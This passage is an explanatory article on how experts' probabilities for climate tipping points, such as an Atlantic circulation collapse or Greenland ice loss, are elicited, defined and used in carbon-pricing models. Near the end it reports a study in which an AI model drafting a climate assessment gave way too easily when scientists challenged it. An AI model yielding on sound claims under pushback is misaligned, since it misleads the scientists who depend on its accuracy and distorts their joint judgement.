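# Expert Probabilities for Climate Tipping Points and Their Use in Policy Analysis

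## What a climate tipping point is, and why its probability is asked of experts

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change that warming started in a large part of the climate system keeps itself going. Climate scientists call that part, such as an ice sheet, an ocean current or a rainforest, a tipping element. Below the threshold, the element changes roughly in proportion to warming. An ice sheet, for example, loses a little more ice with a little more warming. Beyond the threshold, the element's own feedbacks move it to a different state over decades to thousands of years, and cooling the planet may not restore its earlier state.

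Crossing such a threshold could raise sea levels by metres or change weather patterns across whole continents, so anyone comparing climate policies needs some idea of how likely it is. This probability can't be determined from measurements or records, so for about two decades researchers have asked specialists for their own probabilities, which have varied widely.

### Two stable states in a pair of tanks

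The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In the far north the surface water loses heat to the air, grows denser and sinks. Salt also makes water denser, and the current carries salt north from the tropics. If rain and Greenland meltwater dilute the northern surface, less water sinks, the current slows and brings less salt, and the north becomes fresher still. Oceanographers call this loop the salt-advection feedback (Keating, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, Carbon Brief).

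The American oceanographer Henry Stommel analysed such a loop in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (1961), which replaces the ocean with two stirred tanks, one in warm, salty surroundings and the other in cold, fresh ones. A thin tube joins the tanks at the bottom and an overflow joins them at the top. Heat and salt pass between the tanks and their surroundings through porous walls, heat faster than salt. Water flows through the tube from the denser tank to the lighter one at a rate proportional to the difference in density. This circulation mixes heat and salt between the tanks, which reduces the differences that drive it.

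Let f be the flow in the tube, negative when cold water runs along the bottom toward the warm tank, as in the real Atlantic. Three numbers describe the set-up. R is the effect of the surroundings' salinity difference on density, relative to the effect of their temperature difference; δ is the speed at which salt seeps in, relative to heat; λ measures the resistance of the tube. The flow is steady when

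λf = R / (1 + |f|/δ) − 1 / (1 + |f|)

where the first term on the right is the pull of salt and the second the pull of temperature. With R = 2, δ = 1/6 and λ = 1/5, three flows satisfy the equation: about −1.1, −0.30 and +0.23. The slightest disturbance drives the system away from −0.30, but the other two flows persist. At −1.1 the water moves so briskly that the tanks keep only 13 percent of the salinity difference outside their walls, against 48 percent of the temperature difference, and temperature wins. At +0.23 the water is sluggish, the salinity difference has time to build up to 42 percent, and since salt counts double here it narrowly outweighs temperature. The water then runs through the tube backwards.

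More rain and meltwater around the cold tank would raise R. With δ and λ unchanged, the brisk flow continues until R reaches about 2.33. Above that value the equation has no such solution, and the flow reverses. The reversed flow then lasts until R falls to 1, so lowering R back to 2 does not restore the brisk flow. Between 1 and 2.33 the same conditions allow either flow, and the system's history determines which one occurs. Stommel made the same point by varying the resistance λ instead. A slight change in λ could make the circulation jump to a new state, and it would stay there after λ returned to its old value.

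He offered this as an idealised analogy and only wondered whether the ocean might behave the same way. Marotzke (2026), in *Stommel's 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability*, writes that the paper had no scientific precedent and found readers very slowly. Modellers have since reproduced the two states in much more complex climate models, and Keating cites a 2026 review that concludes that today's Atlantic lies in the range where both are possible. In models, the collapsed state is typically a weak, shallow flow rather than a reversed one, commonly below 6 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second). Instruments at 26.5 degrees north recorded an average of about 17 sverdrups between 2004 and 2020. How close the Atlantic is to its tipping point remains in dispute.

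Lenton and colleagues gave a general definition of a tipping point in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008), and it still appears in later reviews such as *Tipping points and cascading transitions*. They define it as a critical value of some control, such as global temperature. At that value, a very small further push changes some feature of the system, such as the strength of the Atlantic flow, by at least a stated amount within a stated time. Lam and Majszak (2022) observe in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* that, for policy purposes, the choice of amount and time rests on what matters to society, a question on which climate scientists have no special expertise.

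### Five systems

Five candidate tipping points recur in the literature on expert probabilities, largely because Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists about them in a survey that later researchers have often used. The table gives the feedback in each and the end state that the survey described. The last column gives the current judgement from *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report. Temperatures are global warming above the pre-industrial level.

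| System | What would keep the change going | End state | Can it tip? (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | Weaker flow brings less salt north, so less water sinks | Sinking in the Labrador Sea stops for good; deep overflow from the Nordic Seas falls by at least 80% | Yes, medium confidence |
| Greenland ice sheet | Melting lowers the surface into warmer air, which melts it faster | Largely ice-free island; about 7 m of sea-level rise | Yes, high confidence; 0.8–3.4 °C |
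| West Antarctic ice sheet | Ice on a bed that deepens inland retreats onto thicker ice, which flows out faster | An archipelago; 3–5 m of sea-level rise | Yes, high confidence; 1–3 °C, perhaps lower |
| Amazon rainforest | Fewer trees return less moisture to the air, so less rain falls | At least half becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | Yes: high confidence locally, medium regionally, low for the whole forest; from 1.5 °C |
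| El Niño | A warmer eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, which warms it further | A Pacific that stays closer to El Niño conditions | No, medium confidence |

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every three to five years, is an exception among the systems in the survey. It looked like a plausible tipping element in 2005, when the survey began. Researchers at the Global Tipping Points project still expect stronger El Niño events in a warmer world, but in *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO)* (2023) they found too little evidence of a critical threshold beyond which the Pacific would switch abruptly or irreversibly. However, Bayr, Lübbecke and Fiedler (2024), in *Is El Niño‐Southern Oscillation a Tipping Element in the Climate System?*, ran one climate model in which the Pacific may lock into an extreme state at 3.7 degrees of warming. The survey's El Niño probabilities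 describe a shift in average conditions, which could well happen without a tipping point.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues state that their confidence ratings concern whether a system can tip under plausible conditions in the coming centuries to millennia, not whether it will. "High confidence" for Greenland means that several independent kinds of evidence point to a self-sustaining collapse beyond some threshold. It is not an estimate of the probability that the world will cross that threshold. For the Atlantic, Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* suggests a threshold near 2 °C but describes the likelihood of tipping as uncertain.

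### Nothing to count, and models that fall short

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there is only one Greenland ice sheet. Geological evidence suggests that it partly collapsed during the warm period between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. It may also have done so in another warm period about 400,000 years ago, when sea levels were perhaps 6 to 13 metres higher than today. The older period did more damage, probably because it lasted longer. Both periods warmed naturally, with the Earth's orbit in a different configuration. These cases, two at most, are good evidence that the ice is vulnerable, but they don't give a frequency of collapse under two centuries of industrial warming.

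The record of the Atlantic circulation is no better for this purpose. Abrupt changes in the circulation accompanied climate swings during the last ice age, when the climate was very different from today's. Continuous measurement across the ocean began only in 2004, and Keating cites research suggesting that scientists will need data until at least 2033 to separate the human influence on the flow from natural variation.

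Lam and Majszak explain why running a climate model many times and counting the collapses doesn't work well as a substitute for asking experts. The models may lack some of the crucial feedbacks, and modellers tune and check them against observations that may contain no tipping event. Rare events require many long simulations, which take a great deal of computing time. Modellers also tend to discard runs that show abrupt changes or unstable behaviour, which biases the sample against the runs that matter here.

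In the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, none of the latest generation of models showed an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic circulation before 2100. The panel had earlier judged a collapse "very unlikely", but it now had only "medium confidence" that one would not occur. Lam and Majszak trace the change to a study of a global ocean model in which the circulation collapsed because fresh water arrived too fast, even though the same total amount might have been safe at a slower pace. Modellers have since obtained abrupt weakening in at least two full Earth system models without adding fresh water by hand or assuming extreme emissions. The lack of collapses in the models was evidently weak evidence that the probability was zero, and the panel had to use its own judgement to see that.

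### Probability as a price

Probability can mean a degree of belief as well as a frequency. If it meant only frequency, nobody could give a probability for the loss of the Greenland ice. Understanding Uncertainty's explanatory page *Subjective degree of belief* uses an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a surgeon gave the first heart transplant patient a 70 percent chance of survival. There were no earlier operations to count, so the number could only express how strongly the surgeon believed the operation would succeed. Statisticians call such a number a subjective probability.

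A bet can define an expert's subjective probability exactly. In one such bet, a ticket pays one dollar if warming triggers the loss of the Greenland ice sheet by 2200, and nothing otherwise. A glaciologist would happily buy the ticket for one cent or sell it for 99. At some price in between, she would be equally willing to buy or sell. If that price is 30 cents, her subjective probability is 0.3, because a 0.3 chance of a dollar is worth 30 cents on average.

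These prices can't be arbitrary. Suppose she also values the opposite ticket, which pays a dollar if the ice sheet survives, at 80 cents. A trader could then sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses ten cents whatever happens to the ice. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her prices follow the rules of probability, which require the prices of the two tickets to add up to a dollar.

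The bet measures an expert's probability only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the ice sheet is lost, which is what Kriegler and colleagues mean when they confine the interpretation to a "risk-neutral" setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records another objection: the price may measure her belief that the event will happen *and* that somebody will pay her, which is lower if nobody can verify the event. This objection is serious here, since Greenland would take a thousand years or more to melt and the moment of no return might pass unnoticed. The bet therefore defines what the number means, but interviewers more often ask experts to compare the strength of their belief with a known frequency, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls in a hundred. An expert who knows too little to name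 one price may give a lower and an upper one, which together form an imprecise probability.

### One by one, or by consensus

Expert elicitation is the formal procedure for obtaining such numbers from specialists. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as a way of seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process, and warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Unlike an ordinary committee report, it preserves each specialist's answer. Kriegler and colleagues sent the anonymised answers back to the participants and let them revise, but did not push them to agree.

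The IPCC instead has teams of authors review the literature and agree on joint wording, with two scales for uncertainty. Terms such as "likely" and "very likely" stand for ranges of probability, while "low", "medium" and "high" confidence express how far the authors trust a finding. An advantage of this procedure is that authors must answer one another's evidence and defend unusual opinions. But the agreed wording can hide how much they disagree. If nine of ten authors put the chance of an Atlantic collapse at 2 percent and the tenth puts it at 40, the average is about 6 percent, the same as if all ten had put it at about 6. The agreed phrase might well be the same too, but a government that wanted to guard against the worst case would care a good deal about the difference. Two groups with quite different disagreements can also settle on "medium confidence", which can't be used in calculations.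 The inadequacy of purely qualitative language is one of the main themes of Morgan's fuller treatment, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*.

The two approaches do overlap, because the panel's rules allow authors to base a likelihood statement on elicited opinions.

### Why an economic model needs the number

Economists compare climate policies with integrated assessment models, which join a simplified economy to a simplified climate. In these models, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming does damage that reduces what later generations can consume. Cutting emissions costs something now and avoids some of that damage. Economists use the models to look for the path of emission cuts, or the carbon tax, that gives the best result over the whole period. William Nordhaus's DICE model, which dates from the early 1990s, is the best-known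 example.

One output of these models is the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the damage that one more ton of emissions will do. Economists can calculate it by running a model with and without the extra ton and adding up the differences in damage, discounted by how far in the future they occur. At 3 percent a year, a dollar of damage a century from now counts for about five cents today. The cost may be given per ton of carbon or per ton of CO2. Because 3.67 tons of CO2 contain one ton of carbon, $100 per ton of carbon is about $27 per ton of CO2.

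Gradual damage is easy to include in an estimate of the social cost of CO2, but a collapse that may or may not happen has to be included as its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. In an invented example, an Atlantic shutdown would cost $20 trillion in present value, and another billion tons of CO2 would raise its probability by one in ten thousand. The expected damage is $2 billion, which adds $2 to the social cost of each ton. An expert who thinks the same emissions raise the probability by one in a thousand would add $20. Leaving the event out because nobody knows its probability has the same effect on the estimate as setting the probability to zero.

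In the example, the price depends on how much the probability of tipping rises with emissions. Someone who thinks the Greenland ice is already doomed and someone who thinks it is perfectly safe would both add nothing to the price for the risk of triggering its loss, because neither believes emissions affect the outcome. A model therefore needs experts to estimate how likely tipping is at several levels of warming, and Kriegler and colleagues asked for probabilities under low, medium and high warming.

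Experts disagree on these probabilities. In an earlier set of interviews that Kriegler and colleagues cite, the scientists who thought a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation was possible gave it probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 by 2100, for warming of 4 to 8 °C. A government could follow one scientist, average their estimates, or compute the best policy for each of a range of beliefs, as the economists Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek did. But it can set only one carbon tax at a time, and must do so before anyone knows which scientist was right.

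## Defining the event and questioning the experts

A question such as "How likely is a collapse of the Atlantic circulation?" is too vague to produce a useful probability because it does not specify how far the flow must weaken, by what date and under how much warming. Two scientists with the same view of the ocean could give different answers because they made different assumptions about these details. Researchers running an elicitation therefore define the event first, then decide whom to ask, in what setting and in what order.

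Two studies illustrate these choices well because they differed at nearly every step. Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007), in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, interviewed 12 leading climate scientists in person about the Atlantic circulation alone. Kriegler and colleagues covered seven possible tipping points with a questionnaire that participants completed on a computer. Besides the five systems in the table above, they asked about a dieback of the northern (boreal) forests and a decline in the ocean's uptake of carbon, which participants considered more speculative.

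| | Zickfeld and colleagues | Kriegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July to September 2004 | October 2005 to April 2006 |
| Participants | 12 | 52, of whom 43 gave probabilities |
| Setting | Interview of five to seven hours, following a 60-page protocol | Computer questionnaire, then e-mail |
| Atlantic event | Flow falls by more than 90% | Labrador Sea sinking stops for good and deep overflow falls by at least 80% |
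| What counts | Collapse occurs, or something irreversibly triggers it, by 2100 | The transition starts or becomes inevitable |
| Warming | Each expert's own range for 2100, mostly about 1–6 °C | Three corridors running to 2200 |
| Form of answer | One probability at each temperature | A lower and an upper probability for each corridor |

### The end state

The Atlantic event in the questionnaire has two parts because the circulation turns over in two main places, the Labrador Sea and the Nordic Seas. Surface water sinks in both, and from the Nordic Seas it then spills over an undersea ridge between Greenland and Scotland into the Atlantic. A shutdown in the Labrador Sea alone would be a much weaker event. Seven of the 12 scientists whom Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed included one in their forecasts for a quadrupling of CO2. But one of the 12 expected sinking in the Nordic Seas to make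 up the loss, and another thought the overturning didn't need deep sinking in either basin. If the definition had mentioned only the Labrador Sea, experts would probably have given higher probabilities for a less damaging event.

The interviewers' definition, a loss of more than 90 percent of the flow, is easier to check with instruments. But one of their experts pointed out that a loss of that size can happen in two ways. The ocean may have a second stable state, like Stommel's tanks, and a pulse of fresh water may push it there permanently. Or it may have no such state, and the flow may decline gradually as the warming and the added fresh water increase. A probability for a loss of more than 90 percent covers both cases, though only the first is a tipping point. The first might also bring net cooling to the North Atlantic region, while the second would not.

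Farmers and loggers could destroy the Amazon rainforest even without climate change, so Kriegler and colleagues told participants to assume that people would clear no more than 20 percent of it in the long run. This isolates the effect of warming, but the resulting probabilities apply only if that assumption holds.

The El Niño question caused the most trouble. *Imprecise probabilities of triggering tipping points in the earth system* (Kriegler and Hall, 2006) lists the original event as a shift to a persistent El Niño regime. Some participants declined to answer, and the event's remoteness was among the reasons they gave. During the revision phase, the team replaced it with a shift of the Pacific's average state toward El Niño-like conditions, which was more plausible but no longer required a tipping point. The team had to leave out the probabilities of one participant who had answered only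 for the original event.

When nobody defines the event, readers can confuse numbers that measure different things. In spring 2026 a study of the Atlantic circulation reported an expected weakening of 51 percent by 2100, and some accounts also quoted a 50 percent chance of a shutdown caused by tipping. climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) explains that the second figure didn't come from the study and appears to have been a separate expert judgement that drew on this and other recent work. A reader who merged the two would mistake an expected loss of about half the current's strength for a 50 percent chance that it shuts down.

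### Triggering or completion

Kriegler and colleagues asked about triggering a transition, which they defined as starting it or making its start inevitable, because the transition itself can take centuries. One participant in the 2005–06 survey estimated that Greenland's ice would take at least 600 years to melt. If asked whether Greenland would be ice-free by 2200, even a scientist who thought the loss already unavoidable would have given a probability close to zero.

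But the moment of triggering is hard to observe, and the team concede that this may have widened the experts' ranges. The team also did not specify temperatures after 2200, so each expert had to make their own assumptions about them. One judged that the loss of Greenland's ice sheet would probably still be avoidable in 2200, however much the planet had warmed. This expert may have thought the ice sheet robust or expected later generations to cool the planet. The probability is the same under either explanation, but a policymaker would draw different lessons from each.

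Zickfeld and colleagues asked about the Atlantic both ways. For a warming of 4 °C by 2100, each expert gave a full probability distribution for the change in flow by that year, which implies a probability of completed collapse. Each expert also gave a separate probability that a collapse "will occur or will be irreversibly triggered" by 2100. Nine experts gave reasonably consistent answers. The other two who could be compared gave a completed collapse rather low probabilities that didn't match their answers to the broader question. These answers need not conflict, since a collapse can begin before 2100 and finish later. But when the interviewers asked the two to explain, one replied that he couldn't readily reconstruct his thinking, and the other sent no correction. The gap may therefore reflect a real view about time lags or only a change of mood during a long day.

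### The year and the warming

The end date also matters because some of the 12 interviewees expected the circulation to lag behind the warming by decades or centuries, and gave a collapse a significant probability only from 2200 on. To capture such views, the interviewers had the interviewees draw the flow as a curve up to 2500, with a 90 percent range at 2200 and 2300. A more recent review, *The Probability of an AMOC Collapse Onset in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), concerns the start of a collapse before 2100. That gives policymakers a date they can use and still allows for a slow collapse afterwards.

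Neither team asked for the overall chance of tipping. That chance depends on future emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them, and an ice specialist has no special knowledge of either. Kriegler and Hall describe how the team split the problem. A simple climate model supplied the chance that a given limit on greenhouse gases would lead to low, medium or high warming, and the experts supplied the chance of triggering for each. The rules of probability join the two:

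P(triggering) = P(triggering | low) × P(low) + P(triggering | medium) × P(medium) + P(triggering | high) × P(high)

where P(triggering | low) means the probability of triggering if warming is low. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a policy gives low, medium and high warming chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that an expert puts the chance of triggering at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. The overall probability is 0.015 + 0.1 + 0.12, or about 0.24. If the climate model's results change, the analyst can redo the sum without going back to the expert.

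The survey defined its three levels of warming as corridors on a graph of temperature up to 2200: below 2 °C, from 2 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C. The team measured warming from 2000, when the planet had already warmed by about 0.6 °C, so "2 °C" there is about 2.6 °C above the pre-industrial level. Each corridor also contains many possible temperature paths. An expert with a definite view might give a probability of 0.1 for a corridor's cool edge and 0.4 for its warm edge, and that range would look like uncertainty about the ice. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges may mix the variation in temperature within a corridor with the experts' uncertainty.

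Zickfeld and colleagues avoided this by asking for the probability of collapse at each temperature within the range the expert thought possible for 2100. But a temperature in 2100 doesn't determine the path either, because the planet could keep warming afterwards or cool again. Norman Julius Steinert explains in a summary by CICERO, the Norwegian climate research centre, that tipping depends on both how far the climate warms and how long it stays beyond a threshold. A short overshoot that would tip a fast system may not tip a slow one.

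The definition of tipping can greatly affect its estimated probability. *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies* (Earth System Dynamics, 2025) summarises a modelling study of tipping under several emission scenarios. According to the news report *Climate tipping points*, the researchers counted an element as tipped either as soon as the temperature passed its threshold or only if the temperature was still above the threshold once the climate had stabilised. The choice hardly mattered when warming rose continuously, but when warming peaked in mid-century and then fell, the first rule could more than double the probability. If a question about "2 °C of warming" doesn't specify what happens to the temperature afterwards, each expert has to choose a rule.

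### Choosing the experts

Zickfeld and colleagues chose their 12 experts using their own knowledge of the field, recent publications and colleagues' advice. They looked for a mix of observers, modellers and specialists in past climates from different countries and schools of thought, and checked the list with a senior expert. When two people declined, the team replaced them with others of similar background. One interviewee, Stefan Rahmstorf, was also a co-author who had helped to design the protocol and choose the experts. The team expected no bias from this because he answered before seeing anyone else's responses, though he had more time than the others to think about the questions.

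Such a panel isn't a random sample of oceanographers, and the share of its members who hold a view doesn't measure the chance that the view is correct. The team wrote, "The route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting." They aimed to cover the range of mainstream opinion. A panel of 12 can do this fairly well, but it leaves out views that the organisers consider beyond the mainstream.

Participation in the larger survey was voluntary, and Kriegler and colleagues warn that scientists who worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. They published the participants' names so that readers could judge the group for themselves. They also argued that the answers varied too widely to look like the work of a like-minded group. This is only partly reassuring, because self-selection could have raised everyone's probabilities somewhat without narrowing the spread.

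Participants also rated their expertise on each tipping point, from 1 for an active researcher to 4 for a leading expert. The team counted participants as "core experts" on a tipping point if they had given it their highest rating, with some allowance for people who worked on both ice sheets or both forests. The label therefore depends on how people rated themselves on one subject relative to their others, so a leading expert and a newcomer could both receive it.

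Five of Zickfeld's 12 interviewees also took part in the later survey. Kriegler and colleagues found it reassuring that the two studies showed a similar pattern of beliefs about the Atlantic, but because the studies shared so many participants, the second confirms the first less strongly than it appears to.

### Interview or questionnaire

The 60-page protocol took two years to develop. Zickfeld and colleagues refined it after a workshop with experts in Nice and tested it on a senior climate scientist. They sent it to the interviewees about two weeks ahead and encouraged them to consult papers and model results during the interview. Two team members conducted every interview together, recorded it and took notes. The interviews began with qualitative tasks. In one, each scientist sorted cards naming physical processes, such as heat loss to the air or mixing in the deep ocean, by their importance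 to the strength of the circulation. The scientists spent hours on the mechanisms that would cause a collapse before they had to give its probability.

An interviewer can also correct an unclear question. During the interviews, the team realised that they had not properly defined the "convection regions" of the North Atlantic, and they then defined them as the ocean north of 45 degrees. In a survey by post or online, such a misunderstanding can go unnoticed until the answers arrive. *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth’s climate by 2050* reports an elicitation about rapid changes in society that could cut emissions. The researchers gave respondents a written definition of the social systems that could tip, but most online respondents described interventions that might tip them.

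Interviews take a lot of time, however. Twelve of them took 60 to 84 hours of the experts' time in total, and the interviewers had to travel to each scientist's institution. Kriegler and colleagues called face-to-face interviews the gold standard but thought them hard to manage with large numbers, and they needed specialists in ice, oceans, forests and the tropical Pacific. They used a computer questionnaire that adapted later questions to earlier answers and checked the answers for consistency as the expert answered. According to Lam and Majszak, the team gave the questionnaire to two successive groups to cover so many fields.

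Experts can also meet and deliberate. In the Delphi method, they answer in several rounds and see one another's answers in between. Zickfeld and colleagues decided against such methods, which are designed to produce agreement, because they wanted the interviews to show how widely opinions varied.

### Two prices for one bet

In the interviews, each expert gave one probability of collapse for each temperature. Kriegler and colleagues thought the evidence on tipping points was too poor to support single probabilities, so they asked for a lower and an upper probability, which they defined exactly in terms of bets.

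The ticket described earlier pays a dollar if warming triggers the loss of the Greenland ice sheet by 2200. A glaciologist with only a vague idea of the chances might buy it for 10 cents or less and sell it for 60 cents or more. At prices in between, she would rather not trade. Her lower probability is 0.1, the highest price at which she will buy, and her upper probability is 0.6, the lowest at which she will sell. Someone who won't trade at any price between zero and a dollar has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, which means complete ignorance. If the two prices are the same, the result is an ordinary subjective probability.

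Her selling price also determines what she would pay for the opposite ticket, which pays a dollar if the ice survives. If she sells the first ticket for 60 cents, she gains 60 cents if the ice survives and loses 40 if it doesn't. Buying the opposite ticket for 40 cents has the same results, so her lower probability for survival is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The lower probabilities of the two outcomes add up to only 0.5, and the shortfall from 1 equals the difference between her buying and selling prices for the first ticket. No trader can exploit this shortfall, because she would pay at most 50 cents for a pair of tickets that is certain to return a dollar.

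It may seem simpler to let her say that the probability is uncertain and describe that uncertainty with another probability distribution. Suppose she thinks every value between 0.1 and 0.6 equally likely. Someone who cares only about the average payoff values the ticket at the mean of the distribution,

P = ∫ p dF(p)

where F is the distribution over the possible probabilities p. Here the mean is 0.35. She would buy at 34 cents and sell at 36, just like a colleague who is sure that the probability is exactly 0.35, and her reluctance to trade has disappeared. For this reason Kriegler and colleagues reject such second-order probabilities as a description of ambiguity, that is, of uncertainty about which probability is right. Their argument concerns a single bet by someone who maximises the average payoff. The shape of F can still matter to someone who expects to learn more, since new evidence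 moves a wide distribution further than a narrow one.

Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, used bets to test whether single probabilities could describe 29 climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. In the simplest version, a scientist first named the value she thought the true sensitivity was equally likely to be above or below. She then chose between winning $50 if a red ball was drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and winning it if a blue one was. Next she chose between winning $50 if the sensitivity was above her value and winning it if it was below. If she was indifferent both times, she gave red and "above" a probability of one half each, so she should also have been indifferent between those two bets. A scientist who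 preferred the urn bet had beliefs about the climate that no single probability could describe.

Five of the 29 made inconsistent choices of this kind. The researchers also gave everyone a test by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which compares an urn of known composition with one of unknown composition. Of the nine who avoided the unknown urn, three were inconsistent about the climate, against two of the other 20. One would expect a difference in this direction if ambiguity were the cause, but the numbers are small and the evidence is weak (P = 0.083). The evidence was somewhat stronger for bets on very high sensitivities. Most of the scientists were apparently content with one probability, at least for one of the most studied quantities in the field. Millner and colleagues expect more ambiguity about the Atlantic circulation, which they didn't test.

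They criticise the 2005–06 survey for assuming that experts' beliefs are imprecise, and argue that researchers should ask for a range only after showing that an expert lacks a single probability. The criticism has some merit. Participants could have given a single probability by entering the same number twice, but Kriegler and Hall report that the team asked them not to make their ranges too narrow, and this instruction must account for some of the width in the answers.

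### Ordering the questions against bias

The instruction was there because people tend to be overconfident: both experts and laypeople usually give ranges for uncertain quantities that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them too often. A related bias is anchoring, in which people start from the first number that comes to mind and adjust too little. For example, an expert who begins with a best estimate of a 30 percent weakening may add 10 points on either side and stop.

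Zickfeld and colleagues therefore left the best estimate until last. They first asked each expert for the most extreme values the expert thought possible. Then they asked the expert to imagine circumstances that might lead to still more extreme values, and only then filled in the middle of the distribution. This order makes experts think about surprises before settling on a best estimate. The team didn't think any procedure could remove these biases completely.

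Kriegler and colleagues elicited probabilities in three steps. Participants first said whether triggering or not triggering was more probable, then rejected the verbal labels, based on the IPCC's scale, that didn't fit their belief, and finally set a lower and an upper bound. For example, a scientist might say that not triggering is more probable and rule out both "likely", which starts at 66 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely", which means less than 1 percent. If she then entered a range from 0.05 to 0.7, the upper bound would contradict her first answer. Because the method works by exclusion, the final range contains every probability a participant isn't prepared to reject.

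Lam and Majszak describe two further devices in the questionnaire. Participants had to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their answers, which made them more cautious about narrow ranges. To counter anchoring, the team phrased questions about the likelihood of triggering as negative statements instead of the usual positive ones. Lam and Majszak say the imagined colleague replaces one bias with another, since experts who fear embarrassment are more likely to understate the probability of tipping. They note that scientists generally regard such conservatism as harmless or even good. But a wider range understates the probability only at its lower end. Its upper end also rises, so a government that plans for the worst case would use a more alarming number than the expert believes.

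Asking about an event can also make it seem possible. A scientist who has never thought seriously about a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet may feel, after reading a precise description of one, that its probability can't be zero. Kriegler and colleagues call this an availability bias. Their remedy was again to ask for a lower and an upper probability, so that participants could express concern with an upper probability above zero and doubt with a lower probability of zero. Participants gave a zero lower probability in 71 percent of cases for low warming, 33 percent for medium and 10 percent for high. The team therefore concentrated on the lower probabilities. However, the remedy protects only these from the bias, and people who feel that zero is too strong an answer may feel the same about the lower bound.

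### Refusing and revising

Participants in the survey could decline to give a probability if they thought it inappropriate to ask for one or didn't consider the event dangerous. Nine of the 52 gave no probabilities, and across the five main events people declined in 17 of 81 responses. Letting experts decline keeps out numbers they would have invented to be polite, but it can also distort the remaining results. One reason scientists gave for declining the Atlantic question was that the event was remote, which amounts to a low probability that was left out of the results. Two others declined because the overall warming would overwhelm the local cooling from a shutdown, though they may have thought the shutdown quite likely.

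The survey's revision round included extensive e-mail discussion to clear up misunderstandings and probably caught some slips, although seeing other people's answers can also anchor an expert's own. Zickfeld and colleagues contacted experts whose answers were inconsistent, but otherwise mostly reported the inconsistencies as they found them. Their two warming scenarios were identical for the first 70 years, the time CO2 takes to double at 1 percent a year, so each expert's two curves for the circulation should have matched over that period. Some curves for the stronger scenario dipped further in those years, which gives a rough measure of the noise, and the team suggest treating the gap as an error bar on the expert's drawing.

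### Elicitations since 2020

Much of the later work still depends on the 2005–06 answers. *Updated assessment of climate tipping elements* traces much of the discussion of tipping points to that exercise, and *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of tipping, draws on Lam and Majszak's review of the exercise when discussing elicitation. Most newer exercises have asked for something other than an individual scientist's probability of an event.

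Ice-sheet researchers have asked experts to estimate amounts of sea-level rise. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports estimates of how much the ice sheets will add by 2100 and 2200 if the planet warms by 2 °C or 5 °C. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) identifies the processes that cause most of the uncertainty, such as surface melt in Greenland. Experts can estimate an amount without defining collapse, and researchers can eventually check the estimate against tide-gauge and satellite measurements. But a metre of sea-level rise doesn't show whether the ice has passed a point of no return, so these estimates can't simply replace the probability of triggering a tipping point.

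The IPCC has continued to prefer consensus. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, reviews the panel's coloured diagrams of how risk grows with temperature, which include the risk of large abrupt changes such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. For years, groups of authors placed the boundaries between colours by consensus, and the earliest group didn't document how. The review recommends a protocol that specifies how to select experts, what information to give them, how to obtain individual as well as consensus judgements, and how to run the discussion. It reports that the panel's 2019 special reports had begun to adopt formal procedures. The IPCC's *Progress Report WGI* (2026) describes a three-day meeting on tipping points that was also meant to build consensus.

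Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, tried a faster way to reach a joint text. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used an assistant based on Gemini, Google's language model, to write an assessment of the stability of the Atlantic circulation. Only a minority had published on the Atlantic circulation before. The group logged about 46 hours in total and estimated that such work normally takes 100 to 200. The assistant wrote the first outline and the first draft of each section. The scientists kept most of its material but wrote 58 percent of the final report themselves.

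Because everyone started from the same draft, there was a clear risk that it would anchor their judgments. Buck and colleagues also found that the assistant gave way too easily when users challenged it and had difficulty combining quantitative results. The scientists' checking limited these problems. But the group produced an agreed report of about 8,000 words, without a separate probability of collapse from each of the 13 scientists, so an economist can't use it to work out how a carbon tax should vary with each scientist's beliefs.

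## Reading the answers: how far apart the experts were

The two studies record what a few dozen scientists believed between 2004 and 2006. Economists and climate modellers still use those probabilities, but expert opinion changes. When Millner and colleagues asked 29 climate scientists about climate sensitivity, for example, the answers were substantially higher than those in a similar study published in 1995.

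### Eleven answers on the Atlantic

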